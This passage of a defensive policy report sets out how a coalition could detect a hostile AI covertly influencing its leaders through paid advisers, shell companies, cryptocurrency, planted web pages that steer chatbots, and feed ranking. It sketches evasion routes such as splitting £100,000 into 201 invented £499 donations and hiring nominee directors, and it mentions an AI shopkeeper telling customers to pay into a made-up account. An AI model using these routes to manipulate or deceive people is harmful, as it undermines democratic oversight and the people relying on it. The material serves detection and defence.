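Registration also depends on a credible threat of punishment, which has weakened in the United States. On her first day as attorney general in February 2025, Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), describes the reduced emphasis on enforcement as the theme of the year. The act still applies, and the Justice Department can enforce it in civil court.

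The change affected the case of Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman. In 2024 prosecutors had accused him of taking about $600,000 from an Azerbaijani state oil company and a Mexican bank, which he denied. Two of the counts came under a related law that bars public officials from acting as foreign agents. In 2025 prosecutors dropped those counts, in line with the new policy, but kept the bribery and money-laundering charges. President Trump pardoned him that December, before a trial. Cuellar's case is the closest of these to a coalition's problem because it concerned whom an elected leader served, though no court ever decided that question.

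### The civil-liberties objection

Critics argue that such laws burden honest people without catching dishonest ones. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills said the first British draft would probably be ineffectual against covert influence while criminalising a huge range of individuals, charities and academics. Governments can also abuse registration to harass opponents. Russia has used its foreign-agent law since 2012 to stigmatise and close independent organisations. In her memo, Bondi gave the risk of "further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion" as one reason for disbanding the task force.

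The British government replied by narrowing the bill's political tier to cover work done for foreign powers instead of any foreign entity, according to the Home Office's *Policy statement on draft regulations for FIRS*. When a Canadian MP raised the danger to civil society, Boegman similarly said that Canada's law covers only arrangements with a foreign principal that target political or governmental processes, and that it isn't meant to restrict anything. An entry on the registry shows that someone has complied with the law, not that they are a covert operative.

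These replies deal fairly well with the burden on charities, but a law narrowed to foreign governments is also less likely to cover a hostile AI. A narrow definition also doesn't help if officials apply it selectively. A coalition has an easier task because it can question only the few dozen people who hold or advise on positions of trust, and leave ordinary members alone. It should ask for facts about their work, not for their opinions. It should also promise that nobody will lose a post merely because of something they declared, or leaders will learn to declare as little as possible.

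### Whether an AI can be a principal

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether an AI system can be a foreign principal, but the legal definitions make that unlikely. The US act refers to individuals, companies and other organisations or combinations of people, and an AI system is none of these. The British definition of a foreign power covers only governments, parts of governments and governing parties.

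The AI's owner may qualify as a foreign principal. If a company in another country used the AI to direct an American adviser, the company would be the principal and the AI would legally be only a tool. If the owner were an American company, there would be no foreign principal. In Britain, even a foreign owner wouldn't count under the political influence tier if it were a private business acting for itself. If the AI had escaped its owner's control, the owner would not have directed the adviser, so the adviser would have no one to register.

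If the AI hired an American adviser through a shell company abroad, the adviser would have to register and name the company, because it is a foreign organisation. The entry would be accurate, but a reader would have no reason to suspect that an AI was involved unless ownership records showed it.

These laws barely cover people who don't know that anyone is directing them. The deputy chief of staff who takes advice from an invented engineer isn't under his orders, so there is no direction under the British scheme. McLennan Ross' *Registry of Foreign Influence Activities Now in Effect*, a guide to the Canadian law, says that a private or professional relationship, shared political views or parallel action isn't expected to amount to an arrangement. The word "request" in the American act might cover some of the engineer's messages. But the act punishes only wilful violations, and she hasn't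 committed one because she believes he is a private citizen of her own country.

### The Clock Tower X filing

Registration has revealed at least one attempt to influence AI systems, although the client was a government. In August 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a consultancy run by Brad Parscale, who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The firm registered under the US act, which requires agents to file their contracts, so anyone could read this one. Responsible Statecraft soon reported that the firm had promised websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning it would try to shape how chatbots discuss a subject. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* later quoted the same clause from the Justice Department filing.

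The Examiner identified 11 websites that looked like independent organisations at first glance but carried statements that Clock Tower X ran them on behalf of Israel. Parscale replied that reporters hadn't "uncovered" anything because his filings disclosed it all. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false claims by Iran. The volume of paperwork supports his claim of disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 50 documents from the firm between 18 May and 2 August 2026, including 38 filings of material it had distributed and short forms for eight individuals.

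A later filing reveals much less. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) updated its agreement with Havas, the advertising group through which Israel employs it. Where the form calls for a full description of its activities, the firm wrote "Activities consistent with the registration". Elsewhere it mentions communications and media services for a campaign against antisemitism. An attached schedule lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million for "digital advertising", totaling $31.5 million. Neither the form nor the schedule mentions chatbots, so someone who read only this filing would take the work for a conventional advertising campaign.

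A second firm's paperwork has the same weakness. 404 Media's *Israel is running a synthetic think tank to influence AI search results* quotes filings in which a company called Piro describes its work for Israel's government advertising agency as "strategic communications and media relations services". Piro's website is more informative. It advertises a ranking of the forums, videos and reviews that most affect AI systems' answers about a client.

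The notices on the websites also reach few of the people they should warn. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month, because their main audience is chatbots. Someone who gets the material through a chatbot will see the notice only if the chatbot passes it on or they open the source. Experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis believe the campaign is working, but the Examiner could not get three leading chatbots to cite the sites. A leader could therefore repeat a registered agent's argument without either of them breaking a rule.

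Clock Tower X disclosed its work because it had a client it could name, a business to protect and a form that Parscale had to sign under penalty of perjury. Someone who helped a hostile AI without realizing it would not know there was anything to declare, and a knowing helper might care little about the penalty. The firm's contract contained far more information than its later summary, which suggests that a coalition should ask for copies of instructions and contracts, and return any form that answers a question by referring to another document.

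### The coalition's own declaration

A coalition can avoid most of the legal difficulties by asking people about their tools, drafts and contacts instead of asking who their principal is. Leaders can answer these questions truthfully without knowing what the answers mean. If asked about a principal, unwitting and dishonest leaders will both answer "nobody". The form below is a new proposal that nobody has tested.

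| Field | What the person writes | What an investigator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | Every assistant used for coalition business in the past six months, on any device, and for which tasks | Subscriptions, expense claims and the list of approved tools |
| Control of the assistants | Who pays for each one, who wrote its standing instructions and who can change them | Invoices and the administrator's settings |
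| Drafting | Everyone, human or AI, who writes or summarises the person's speeches, memos and voting options | Earlier drafts and colleagues' forms |
| Online-only contacts | Anyone who has advised on coalition business but whom the person has never met, with the date and manner of first contact | Colleagues' forms and the messages themselves |
| Gifts and offers | Money, travel, jobs, research and free services, including offers the person refused | Accounts, diaries and other people's forms |
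| Instructions | Copies of any contract, brief or written request to take a position | The other party's copy |

The declaration's field on AI assistants has to cover private accounts. Otherwise a leader could leave out heavy chatbot use by treating it as private, as Karsten Wildberger's ministry in effect did.

The form lists refused offers because they may show whom an adversary is approaching. An honest leader who turned down a paid fellowship may have a colleague who accepted one from the same source. Free services belong on the form too, since the engineer's two years of advice would have been expensive if he had charged for it.

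Senior aides should fill in the same form as their leaders, because a leader often doesn't know where an aide's material comes from. Leaders and aides should update the form twice a year and report new contacts or assistants within 14 days, the period Canada allows for new arrangements. To protect privacy, the form should leave out friends and relatives who play no part in coalition business, and only the investigators and the panel should see it. They should keep it on paper, like the rest of the leader's file.

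### Catching false and ignorant declarations

The deputy chief of staff would honestly list the engineer as an online-only contact who first wrote to her two years ago, after reading an article of hers, and who has never asked for money. Her leader, who has never heard of the engineer, would name her as the author of the energy memos and not mention him. Neither form would be worrying by itself, but together they would show that a man nobody has met contributes to the leader's energy policy, which is reason enough to arrange a meeting with him.

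An honest declaration can also be wrong. The adviser who writes reports for a supposed hedge fund would name the fund and attach his contract. An investigator could visit the fund's office and ask for the person who signed the contract. If nobody there has heard of the adviser, he has been deceived too, and he will probably want to help find out who was paying him.

Deliberate lies are harder to catch. Suppose a campaign director declares that he drafts his own strategy papers and uses one approved assistant to correct his spelling. In fact, a consultant he knows to be working for the hostile AI sends him finished papers every Sunday. The investigator picks one paper at random and asks for the earlier drafts. There are none, and the file's history shows that 2,000 words were added at once late on a Sunday evening. An aide also reports on her own form that the same consultant offered her a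 fellowship, which she refused.

The director might have an innocent explanation, such as writing in another program and pasting in the result. A hostile AI could also have altered the file's history, or approached the aide to cast suspicion on the director. The investigator should therefore ask the director in person how he wrote the paper and who helped, before revealing what the aide declared. If he names the consultant at once, he may only have been embarrassed about getting help. If he denies knowing the consultant and the investigator then finds messages between them, the coalition has caught him lying about a relevant fact, though it still has to show who employs the consultant.

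Some people will declare nothing. The Home Office's *Guidance on information notices issued under the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) explains that the British government can send an information notice, a formal demand for details, to someone it suspects of having an arrangement to register. A coalition could likewise send a written question about a particular contact or payment, with two weeks to reply. It can't imprison anyone for ignoring the question, but it can exclude them from closed sessions until they answer. It should also let people correct a form without penalty for a month after they file it, because most omissions will come from people forgetting.

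Random checks would make lying riskier without requiring investigators to suspect anyone first. If investigators fully check a quarter of the forms every six months, chosen at random each time, each person has a 68% chance of being checked at least once within two years. If a check exposes a liar only half the time, the chance of catching a given liar in that period falls to about 41%. That may deter a campaign director with a career to lose, but it wouldn't help with an aide who compiles the leader's morning summary without knowing that the hostile AI wrote much of the material in it, because that aide could complete every field correctly.

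## Tracing a leader's money

A declaration contains only what the leader knows and chooses to write down. Banks, employers and company registries keep their own financial records, which give investigators a second source. A coalition also has to find out who is behind the people who pay its leaders, which a clearance check does not cover.

### How to run the check

The investigator starts by listing everyone who has paid the leader or lent them money in the past five years, including campaign donors. The list should also cover the employers of close family and the funders of any organisation the leader runs or founded. It includes lenders because someone who can call in a loan, or quietly forgive it, has influence over the borrower. The leader signs a letter allowing the bank to give statements directly to the investigator, preferably on paper at a branch, since a hostile AI or a dishonest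 leader could alter a downloaded copy.

Politicians often object to disclosing family finances. In December 2026 Malta's government announced a more detailed declaration for ministers and members of parliament. It will cover loans and cryptocurrency but leave out a spouse's assets unless the politician benefits from them. The prime minister, Robert Abela, argued that banks already scrutinise politicians' spouses. The Shift's *Abela keeps loophole to hide spouse’s assets* (2026) points out that the banks' scrutiny isn't public and that the government hasn't defined "benefit". A coalition could ask who employs each close relative and roughly how much the relative earns, and show the answers only to the investigators and the panel.

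The investigator then compares the leader's spending with known income. Tax investigators do this by adding the rise in a person's net worth to what they spent, then subtracting their known income after tax. Suppose a leader's savings grew by £45,000 over two years in which she spent £130,000 and took home £140,000. That leaves £35,000 unexplained. She may have inherited it, and should have a chance to say so. This method misses cash that a leader hides and spends without a record. People who buy their groceries with hidden cash tend to use their cards less, so the investigator should also ask about a sudden fall in ordinary card spending.

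The investigator next identifies who ultimately owns or controls each payer, and repeats the whole check after the leader takes office. British ministers declare their interests within 14 days of appointment and then on a regular cycle, according to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026). A coalition could repeat its check every six months and continue for a year or two after the leader steps down, because an adversary can promise a reward after the leader leaves office. Britain has rules on jobs after government partly for that reason, but *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that critics call them "toothless".

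### Who owns the payer

The beneficial owner of a company is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if someone else's name is on the paperwork. A shell company has little or no business of its own and may exist only to hold money or pass it on. A nominee lends their name to the real owner, and a nominee donor gives away another person's money as if it were their own. *The Rycroft Review* (Rycroft, 2026), a government-commissioned study of foreign money in British politics, cites a test by journalists in which five of the six main parties accepted donations structured to get round the ban on foreign donors.

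British companies must name in a public register anyone who holds more than a quarter of their shares or votes, or who controls them in another way. Since November 2025, the government has been phasing in identity checks on directors and owners.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. According to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, a 2021 law made most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, and its supporters hoped this would expose shell companies. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that American companies would never have to report again and that officials would delete what Americans had already filed. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the country still have to report,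 as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. The public could never read these reports, so a coalition loses little directly, but the police will have less information if it asks them for help.

Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so in principle an investigator can follow a coin more easily than a banknote. However, the ledger shows only the addresses of the wallets that hold the coins, and anyone can open a wallet without giving a name. Investigators can usually identify the owner only when someone exchanges the coins for pounds or dollars at a business that checks its customers' identities.

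### What Washington and London require

Since 1978, US law has required the president, members of Congress and senior officials to publish yearly reports on their income, assets, debts and gifts. The reports give most amounts only in broad ranges, and they name a spouse's employer but not the spouse's salary. Candidates' campaigns must name donors who give more than $200, but some non-profits that spend on politics can keep their donors secret.

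Britain's roughly 120 ministers give more detail, but in confidence. They fill in a form for their department's top official, listing their shares, property, trusts, past jobs and tax affairs, and any relevant interests of close family. The Independent Adviser reviews the forms and publishes only the interests relevant to a minister's work, because he thinks publishing everything would intrude too much on families. Officials then advise the minister, for example, to sell an asset or stay out of a decision. The adviser's account of the process gives no indication that anyone checks the forms against bank records, so the process can manage conflicts that ministers declare but is unlikely to find any they hide.

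After the Mandelson case, the government asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, to review these disclosures along with lobbying and jobs after office. The commission published 37 recommendations in July 2026, according to Durrant's *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life*. Allott reports that on disclosure it mainly wanted less duplication, better technology and an easier way for the public to find officials' interests. These changes would help honest ministers and curious voters but would not reveal a secret payment. The commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote in October in its *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum on reform had slowed.

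Britain's rules on political donations are changing faster. Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, reported in March 2026 that foreign interference was persistent but still affected only the margins of political life. In its formal reply, *The Rycroft Review* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026), the government accepted all his recommendations. It is adding most of those on donations to a bill already before Parliament.

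| Source of the donation | Weakness in the old rules | What the government plans |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | A shell company with no real earnings could give without limit | Tie donations to profits after tax, measured over five years |
| British voters living abroad | Parties struggle to trace where the money came from | Cap donations at £100,000 a year |
| Cryptocurrency | Parties struggle to establish who owns it | Ban donations of any size until regulation improves |
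| Any large donor | Parties design their own checks | Make parties assess the risk of gifts over £11,180, and make large donors declare whether the money was once cryptocurrency |

The House of Commons passed the bill in September 2026, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*. The cryptocurrency clause in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) requires a party to treat any cryptocurrency gift as coming from someone who isn't allowed to donate. *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026) reports that the House of Lords was still examining the bill in late November. But once it becomes law, the ban and the cap on overseas voters' donations will apply to donations made since 25 March 2026.

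Rycroft acknowledges that some routes will stay open. A donor can sell cryptocurrency and give the proceeds, although the money then has to pass a bank's checks. A foreign backer could also inflate a British company's profits by paying it for worthless work, and the company could donate those profits. Enforcement has also been weak. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption (2026) calculates that the Electoral Commission concludes 89% fewer investigations than it did in 2019.

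### Nathan Gill

The government commissioned Rycroft's review after the Nathan Gill scandal (Transparency International UK, 2026). Gill represented Wales in the European Parliament from 2014 until Brexit in January 2020, and in 2021 he briefly led the Welsh branch of Reform UK, a right-wing party. In November 2025 a judge sentenced him to ten and a half years in prison for eight counts of bribery. His contact was Oleg Voloshyn, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician. According to the sentencing remarks in *R v Nathan Gill* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the requests and the money ultimately came from Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician and close friend of Vladimir Putin.

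In December 2018 Gill read out word for word a parliamentary speech, written by Voloshyn, that accused Ukraine of suppressing the press. He later used a debate on Kazakhstan to defend a Ukrainian television channel with links to Medvedchuk. Voloshyn offered him 2,000 euros for an interview criticising Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and promised him about 5,000 for getting other members of the parliament to give interviews. Gill also submitted a written question to the European Commission on Voloshyn's instructions. Police estimate that he took at least £40,000 in all, according to the South China Morning Post (2025).

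Police stopped Gill at Manchester Airport in September 2021, as he was about to fly to Moscow, and took his phone. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Former MEP jailed after accepting bribes to make pro-Russian statements* describes messages on it about "Xmas gifts" and "postcards", and others that openly discussed sums of "5k". Officers who searched his home in Anglesey found around 5,000 euros and 5,000 dollars in cash. The FBI, which had intercepted Voloshyn in Washington in July 2021, supplied evidence that he had sent the messages. The judge noted that almost all the evidence came from Gill's own phone.

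The court did not consider why disclosure rules had missed the payments, but there are three likely reasons. Members of the European Parliament reported their own outside income, and Gill had no intention of reporting a bribe. He took cash, some of it in Kyiv, so there was no bank transfer to find. The amounts were also small. Over the two years from the first paid speech to the last known payment, £40,000 is less than £400 a week, which a well-paid politician could spend without attracting attention. The CPS, which prosecuted him, said his activities ended only because Brexit removed him from a useful position.

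Gill's scripted statements were easier to trace than his money. Police compared his public statements with the scripts on his phone and found that some were almost identical. Within three days in March 2019, five other members also made comments that followed Voloshyn's lines. An investigator who asked Gill for earlier drafts of his December speech might have found that he had none, but nobody had an obvious reason to ask at the time.

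### When the payer is an AI

AI agents already handle money on a small scale. In the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and at one point Claude told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a payment system that lets software buy online services without a person approving each purchase.

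Rycroft lists AI among his reasons for pausing cryptocurrency donations, because AI can help someone split a large sum into gifts too small for a party to report. He gives no example of this, and no cryptocurrency donation had yet been large enough for a party to report. There also appears to be no public case of an AI system paying a politician on its own initiative.

How a hostile AI might do so is therefore conjecture. It could open a cryptocurrency wallet by itself. It would need people to form a British company, since the law requires at least one human director, but it could hire them online under a false name. If five of them each held a fifth of the shares, none would hold enough for the company to have to name them as owners. The bill as Rycroft describes it would still let a company without such an owner donate if it met the other conditions. Britain also lets parties accept gifts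 of less than £500 from anyone, so an AI could invent 201 donors and give a party £100,000 in gifts of £499, without the tedium a human fraudster would face.

Hiring people would also expose the AI, because they keep emails and can answer an investigator's questions. The greater danger is that the investigator stops too early. Ownership rules assume that every chain of ownership ends with a person, so a nominee with a passport and a plausible story looks like the real owner. The investigator should therefore visit the supposed owner and ask why the company hired this particular leader, who made that decision and when the two last met. A coalition could check small gifts by visiting donors chosen at random. If one in ten donors is invented, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one invented donor.

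### A fee traced through three companies

Suppose in the year before a man joined the council, a consultancy in Leeds paid him £24,000 for four short reports on grain prices. The consultancy's owner is on the public register, has a real office and remembers him well. She tells the investigator that the work came from a single client, a research company in Delaware, which paid her £30,000 and asked for him by name.

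Delaware doesn't publish the names of company owners, and the US Treasury no longer collects them. The address on the contract belongs to an agent that forwards mail for thousands of companies, and the consultant has only had video calls with the director who signed it. But the contract names a parent company in Cyprus, whose only director and shareholder is a retired teacher.

The investigator flies out to see her. She says she gets 300 euros a month to sign documents that arrive by email, and she believes she is helping a shipping family avoid publicity. She shows him the company's bank statements. All its money came from a cryptocurrency exchange, where she is the registered customer. The coins came from a wallet that had received several hundred small transfers in one week. The investigator can see every transfer on the public ledger, but none of the wallets has a name attached, so he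 can't trace the money any further.

The investigator has no proof that an AI was involved. A foreign government, a tax evader or a family avoiding publicity could have built the same chain. Police might get further by demanding the exchange's login records, which a coalition cannot do. The investigator can still find out whether anyone used the four reports. If nobody did, the fee looks like payment for worthless work, which Rycroft warns about. But the council member may have written the reports in good faith and never heard of any company except the one in Leeds. The panel could ask him to repay the fee and keep him out of decisions on grain until it knows more.

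A trace like this might take three weeks, so a coalition can't trace every payer. It should start with those that provide a large share of the leader's income or appeared shortly before the leader changed position on something important. It should also trace a few others, chosen at random, because a hostile AI could keep each payment small.

### Influence without payment

No financial check would uncover the retired engineer, because he gives his advice for free. Flattery and slanted information don't appear on a bank statement either. An AI that can get what it wants by persuasion has good reason to avoid paying, since payment requires accomplices and leaves records.

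Most of the people who repeated Voloshyn's lines in 2019 are not known to have been paid. Gill recruited fellow members of the European Parliament from Britain, Germany and France. Prosecutors did not allege that the first colleagues he recruited knew about his money, and the judge said there was no evidence that the later ones did. Gill had told Voloshyn that the German member would not need "rewarding". An investigator checking these colleagues' accounts would probably have found nothing wrong, even though Medvedchuk was boasting to his friends about what they had said.

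## Checking the information that reaches a leader

Investigators have to examine the information a leader receives, because background checks, declarations and bank statements would not reveal that an honest aide's morning summary draws on articles the hostile AI wrote. They need to know what reaches the leader in an ordinary week, who or what selected it, and what the selection left out.

### How selection works

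A social media platform ranks far more posts than anyone can read, largely by how likely the user is to react to them. A search engine orders pages by estimated relevance and quality. An AI summary merges a handful of pages into one answer, which can hide disagreement between them. An aide who writes a two-page briefing also leaves out most of what they read. All four steps may shape a single paragraph written for the leader, for instance when an aide reads the AI summary above some search results, opens an article that a colleague found in a feed, and then writes the paragraph.

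A leader can check a false statement against a document or ask someone who was there, but an omission is harder to notice because there is no statement to check. Helming and Marsh give two invented chatbot answers to a question about the best way to reduce traffic. One recommends charging drivers because it is most efficient, while the other recommends public transport because it serves all income groups. Both answers are defensible, so a fact-checker would pass either, but a minister who read only one would have fewer options to choose from and wouldn't know it.

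Chatbots also leave out where their information comes from. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the British think tank Demos tested five AI models on 50 propaganda claims from a fake Russian human rights organisation. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without mentioning that the organisation was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model it has since retired, which was never the public version of ChatGPT.

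### Two experiments on ranking

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the X feeds of American volunteers during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in November 2025. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to an AI model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts further down some participants' feeds and added about 11 a day to others' for a week. Control groups saw their normal feeds.

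People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American public feeling. Asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that they hadn't removed any posts, so an investigator looking for missing posts would have found them all, but further down the feed than most people scroll.

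In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often.

Among the roughly 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow activist accounts, which they keep following after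 it is switched off. They can't rule out that the two groups differed in some other way, since people had chosen their original feed.

X's algorithm did not change how people felt about the opposing party, but the re-ranking by Piccardi and colleagues did. This suggests that ranking posts for a particular effect can achieve things that ordinary commercial ranking does not. A hostile AI would have to break into a platform to do this directly, but it could also write posts and use fake accounts to make them popular. The effects in both experiments were small, and neither experiment tested leaders or a campaign aimed at one person. Still, the *Nature* result gives investigators a reason to check which accounts a leader has started following in the past year and who suggested them. Changing the leader's feed setting may not undo the effects of the old one.

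### The dispute over the Pravda network

A hostile AI could also plant web pages for chatbots to find. The best-known suspected use of this tactic is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. Researchers suspected that the network was aimed at AI systems because it published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, while its English-language site had only about 955 visitors a month. Other governments have tried something similar, as the Clock Tower X filing showed.

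NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumed it was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

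*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to very specific questions that reputable media had not covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are subjects with little reliable information available, more than deliberate manipulation.

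They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged. NewsGuard did count an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. But 13 questions are too few to establish a general rate, and the Harvard researchers call their own work preliminary.

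Newer results are closer to the Harvard study's. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July test, run jointly with NewsGuard, in which six chatbots answered 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters and failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. None of the questions came from someone trying to extract misinformation, which may explain part of the improvement since 2025.

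The data-void explanation is fairly reassuring for the general public, because few people ask narrow questions about obscure subjects, but coalition leaders ask them all the time. Reputable newspapers have probably never reported what dockworkers in one port think of a proposed settlement, so a hostile AI would only have to publish something on the subject, with no good journalism to outweigh. The Harvard study notes that someone can create a data void on purpose.

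Planted material can also change a chatbot's answers quickly. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) cites an experiment by Caucus AI, a research company, in which new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. After a candidate for Missouri's legislature added a question-and-answer page to his website, a chatbot that had recommended his opponent recommended him instead.

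### The information inventory

Investigators can begin by asking the leader to list everything they read, hear and search for in one normal week, including podcasts, group chats and car radio. The leader should keep the list in a paper notebook and leave out private family matters. The procedure below is a new, untested proposal.

| What reaches the leader | Copy to keep | What to compare it with |
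|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | The first 100 posts, at a random time each day | Two other leaders' feeds and a new account's |
| Search results | The exact search and the first page of results | The same search on someone else's device |
| AI answers and summaries | The question, the full answer and its sources | The same question from another account, and in another language |
| Staff briefings | The briefing and everything the aide read for it | A briefing by an aide who hasn't seen the original |
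| Meetings and calls | A handwritten list of who spoke to the leader and about what | Other leaders' lists, and the requests that staff turned down |

Gauthier and colleagues show that keeping copies of a feed is practical. Their browser extension saved the first 100 posts that each volunteer would see under both settings. A coalition could do this without software by having someone photograph the leader's screen with a separate camera. A screenshot would be less reliable, because a hostile AI that controlled the leader's phone could alter it.

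The investigator then looks for differences, especially missing subjects. One way is to pick ten events from a printed newspaper and the branches' own reports, then ask how many the leader heard about and how. If the leader heard about every quarrel among the members but none of their successes, someone should find out where news of the successes stopped.

Chatbots give varying answers to the same question, so a single difference means little. In the Harvard study, repeated answers from Google's Gemini differed 17% of the time on whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. The investigator should ask each question at least five times from each account. To check whether an assistant favours a particular person or country, the investigator needs a swap test, which repeats the question with one detail changed.

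To check the morning summary, the investigator could pick ten forum posts or newsletter articles at random and ask branch secretaries to introduce the authors in person. If the hostile AI wrote a third of the material, the chance that at least one of the ten has no real author is 98%. Some genuine members will have posted under false names, so one missing author is a reason to check more items.

Leaders should also keep at least one source that passes only through people. For example, two members could visit branches chosen by lot, talk to people face to face and report to the leader in person from handwritten notes. If they speak to 30 randomly chosen members, the result could be off by 18 percentage points. That is too imprecise to predict a close vote, but it would expose a summary that puts support for a settlement at 70% when the true figure is 30%. The members they meet will have read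 things online, so the visitors should ask what people have seen or experienced firsthand as well as what they think.

### Five briefings with two sources

Pages that look independent often have a common origin. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR traced 80% of the sources on the Pravda network's German site to Telegram channels.

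Suppose a leader has to decide whether to support a one-day strike at data centres. Five briefings warn that it would endanger hospitals, so the leader concludes that the risk is well established. An investigator traces each warning back to someone who counted or saw something.

| Briefing | What it cites | Where the claim began |
|---|---|---|
| Policy unit's memo | A trade magazine | Engineers' survey of 14 hospitals |
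| Allied think tank's report | "Industry estimates" | Engineers' survey of 14 hospitals |
| Lawyer's note, written with a chatbot | Two health websites | Blog post by a "former hospital manager" |
| Regional organiser's email | A newspaper column | Blog post by a "former hospital manager" |
| Morning summary | Six forum posts | Blog post by a "former hospital manager" |

The investigator notices that the websites, the column and four of the forum posts all misspell the same hospital's name, as the blog does. The blog says most hospitals would lose access to patient records, but nobody can find its author. The engineers are real, and they show the investigator their survey forms. They found that three of the 14 hospitals had no backup system.

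The leader now has one source worth using, and it supports a narrower conclusion than any of the briefings. The coalition could hold the strike and exempt the data centres that serve hospitals without a backup, once it has checked for others beyond the 14. The investigator still doesn't know whether the hostile AI wrote the blog or a real manager exaggerated. All five briefing writers acted honestly, and each probably felt more confident after hearing that the others agreed.

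### When advisers agree

Advisers can also agree because they used similar chatbots, even if they never read the same article. Helming and Marsh call this convergence and say it happens because models tend to give the same few standard answers.

Forecasting research suggests how much weight such agreement deserves. If the errors of *n* advisers have an average correlation of *r*, the group is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent advisers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between AI agents running the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% a single agent got. At the same correlation, five aides who each passed on an answer from the same chatbot would be worth about 1.3 independent advisers. Aides who thought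 critically about the answers would be worth more.

Using chatbots from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures need some caution, since *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance would predict simply because some questions are harder than others. Human experts may also share mistakes on hard questions.

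Similar wording is weak evidence that advisers have stopped thinking for themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) argues that AI coding assistants seem to standardise programmers' style while leaving their overall approaches diverse. An investigator should therefore focus less on matching headings than on whether the advisers considered the same options, relied on the same facts and overlooked the same objection. Comparing the questions they asked the AI will also help, since two aides who both asked about "the most efficient solution" had already narrowed the range of answers they were likely to get.

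Advisers, like leaders, should write down their views before they consult a chatbot, and at least one adviser should work without AI. If a leader also wants several AI opinions, three may be enough. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who consulted a small panel of AI advisers made more accurate decisions than those who consulted one, but larger panels brought no further benefit.

### How the check can fail

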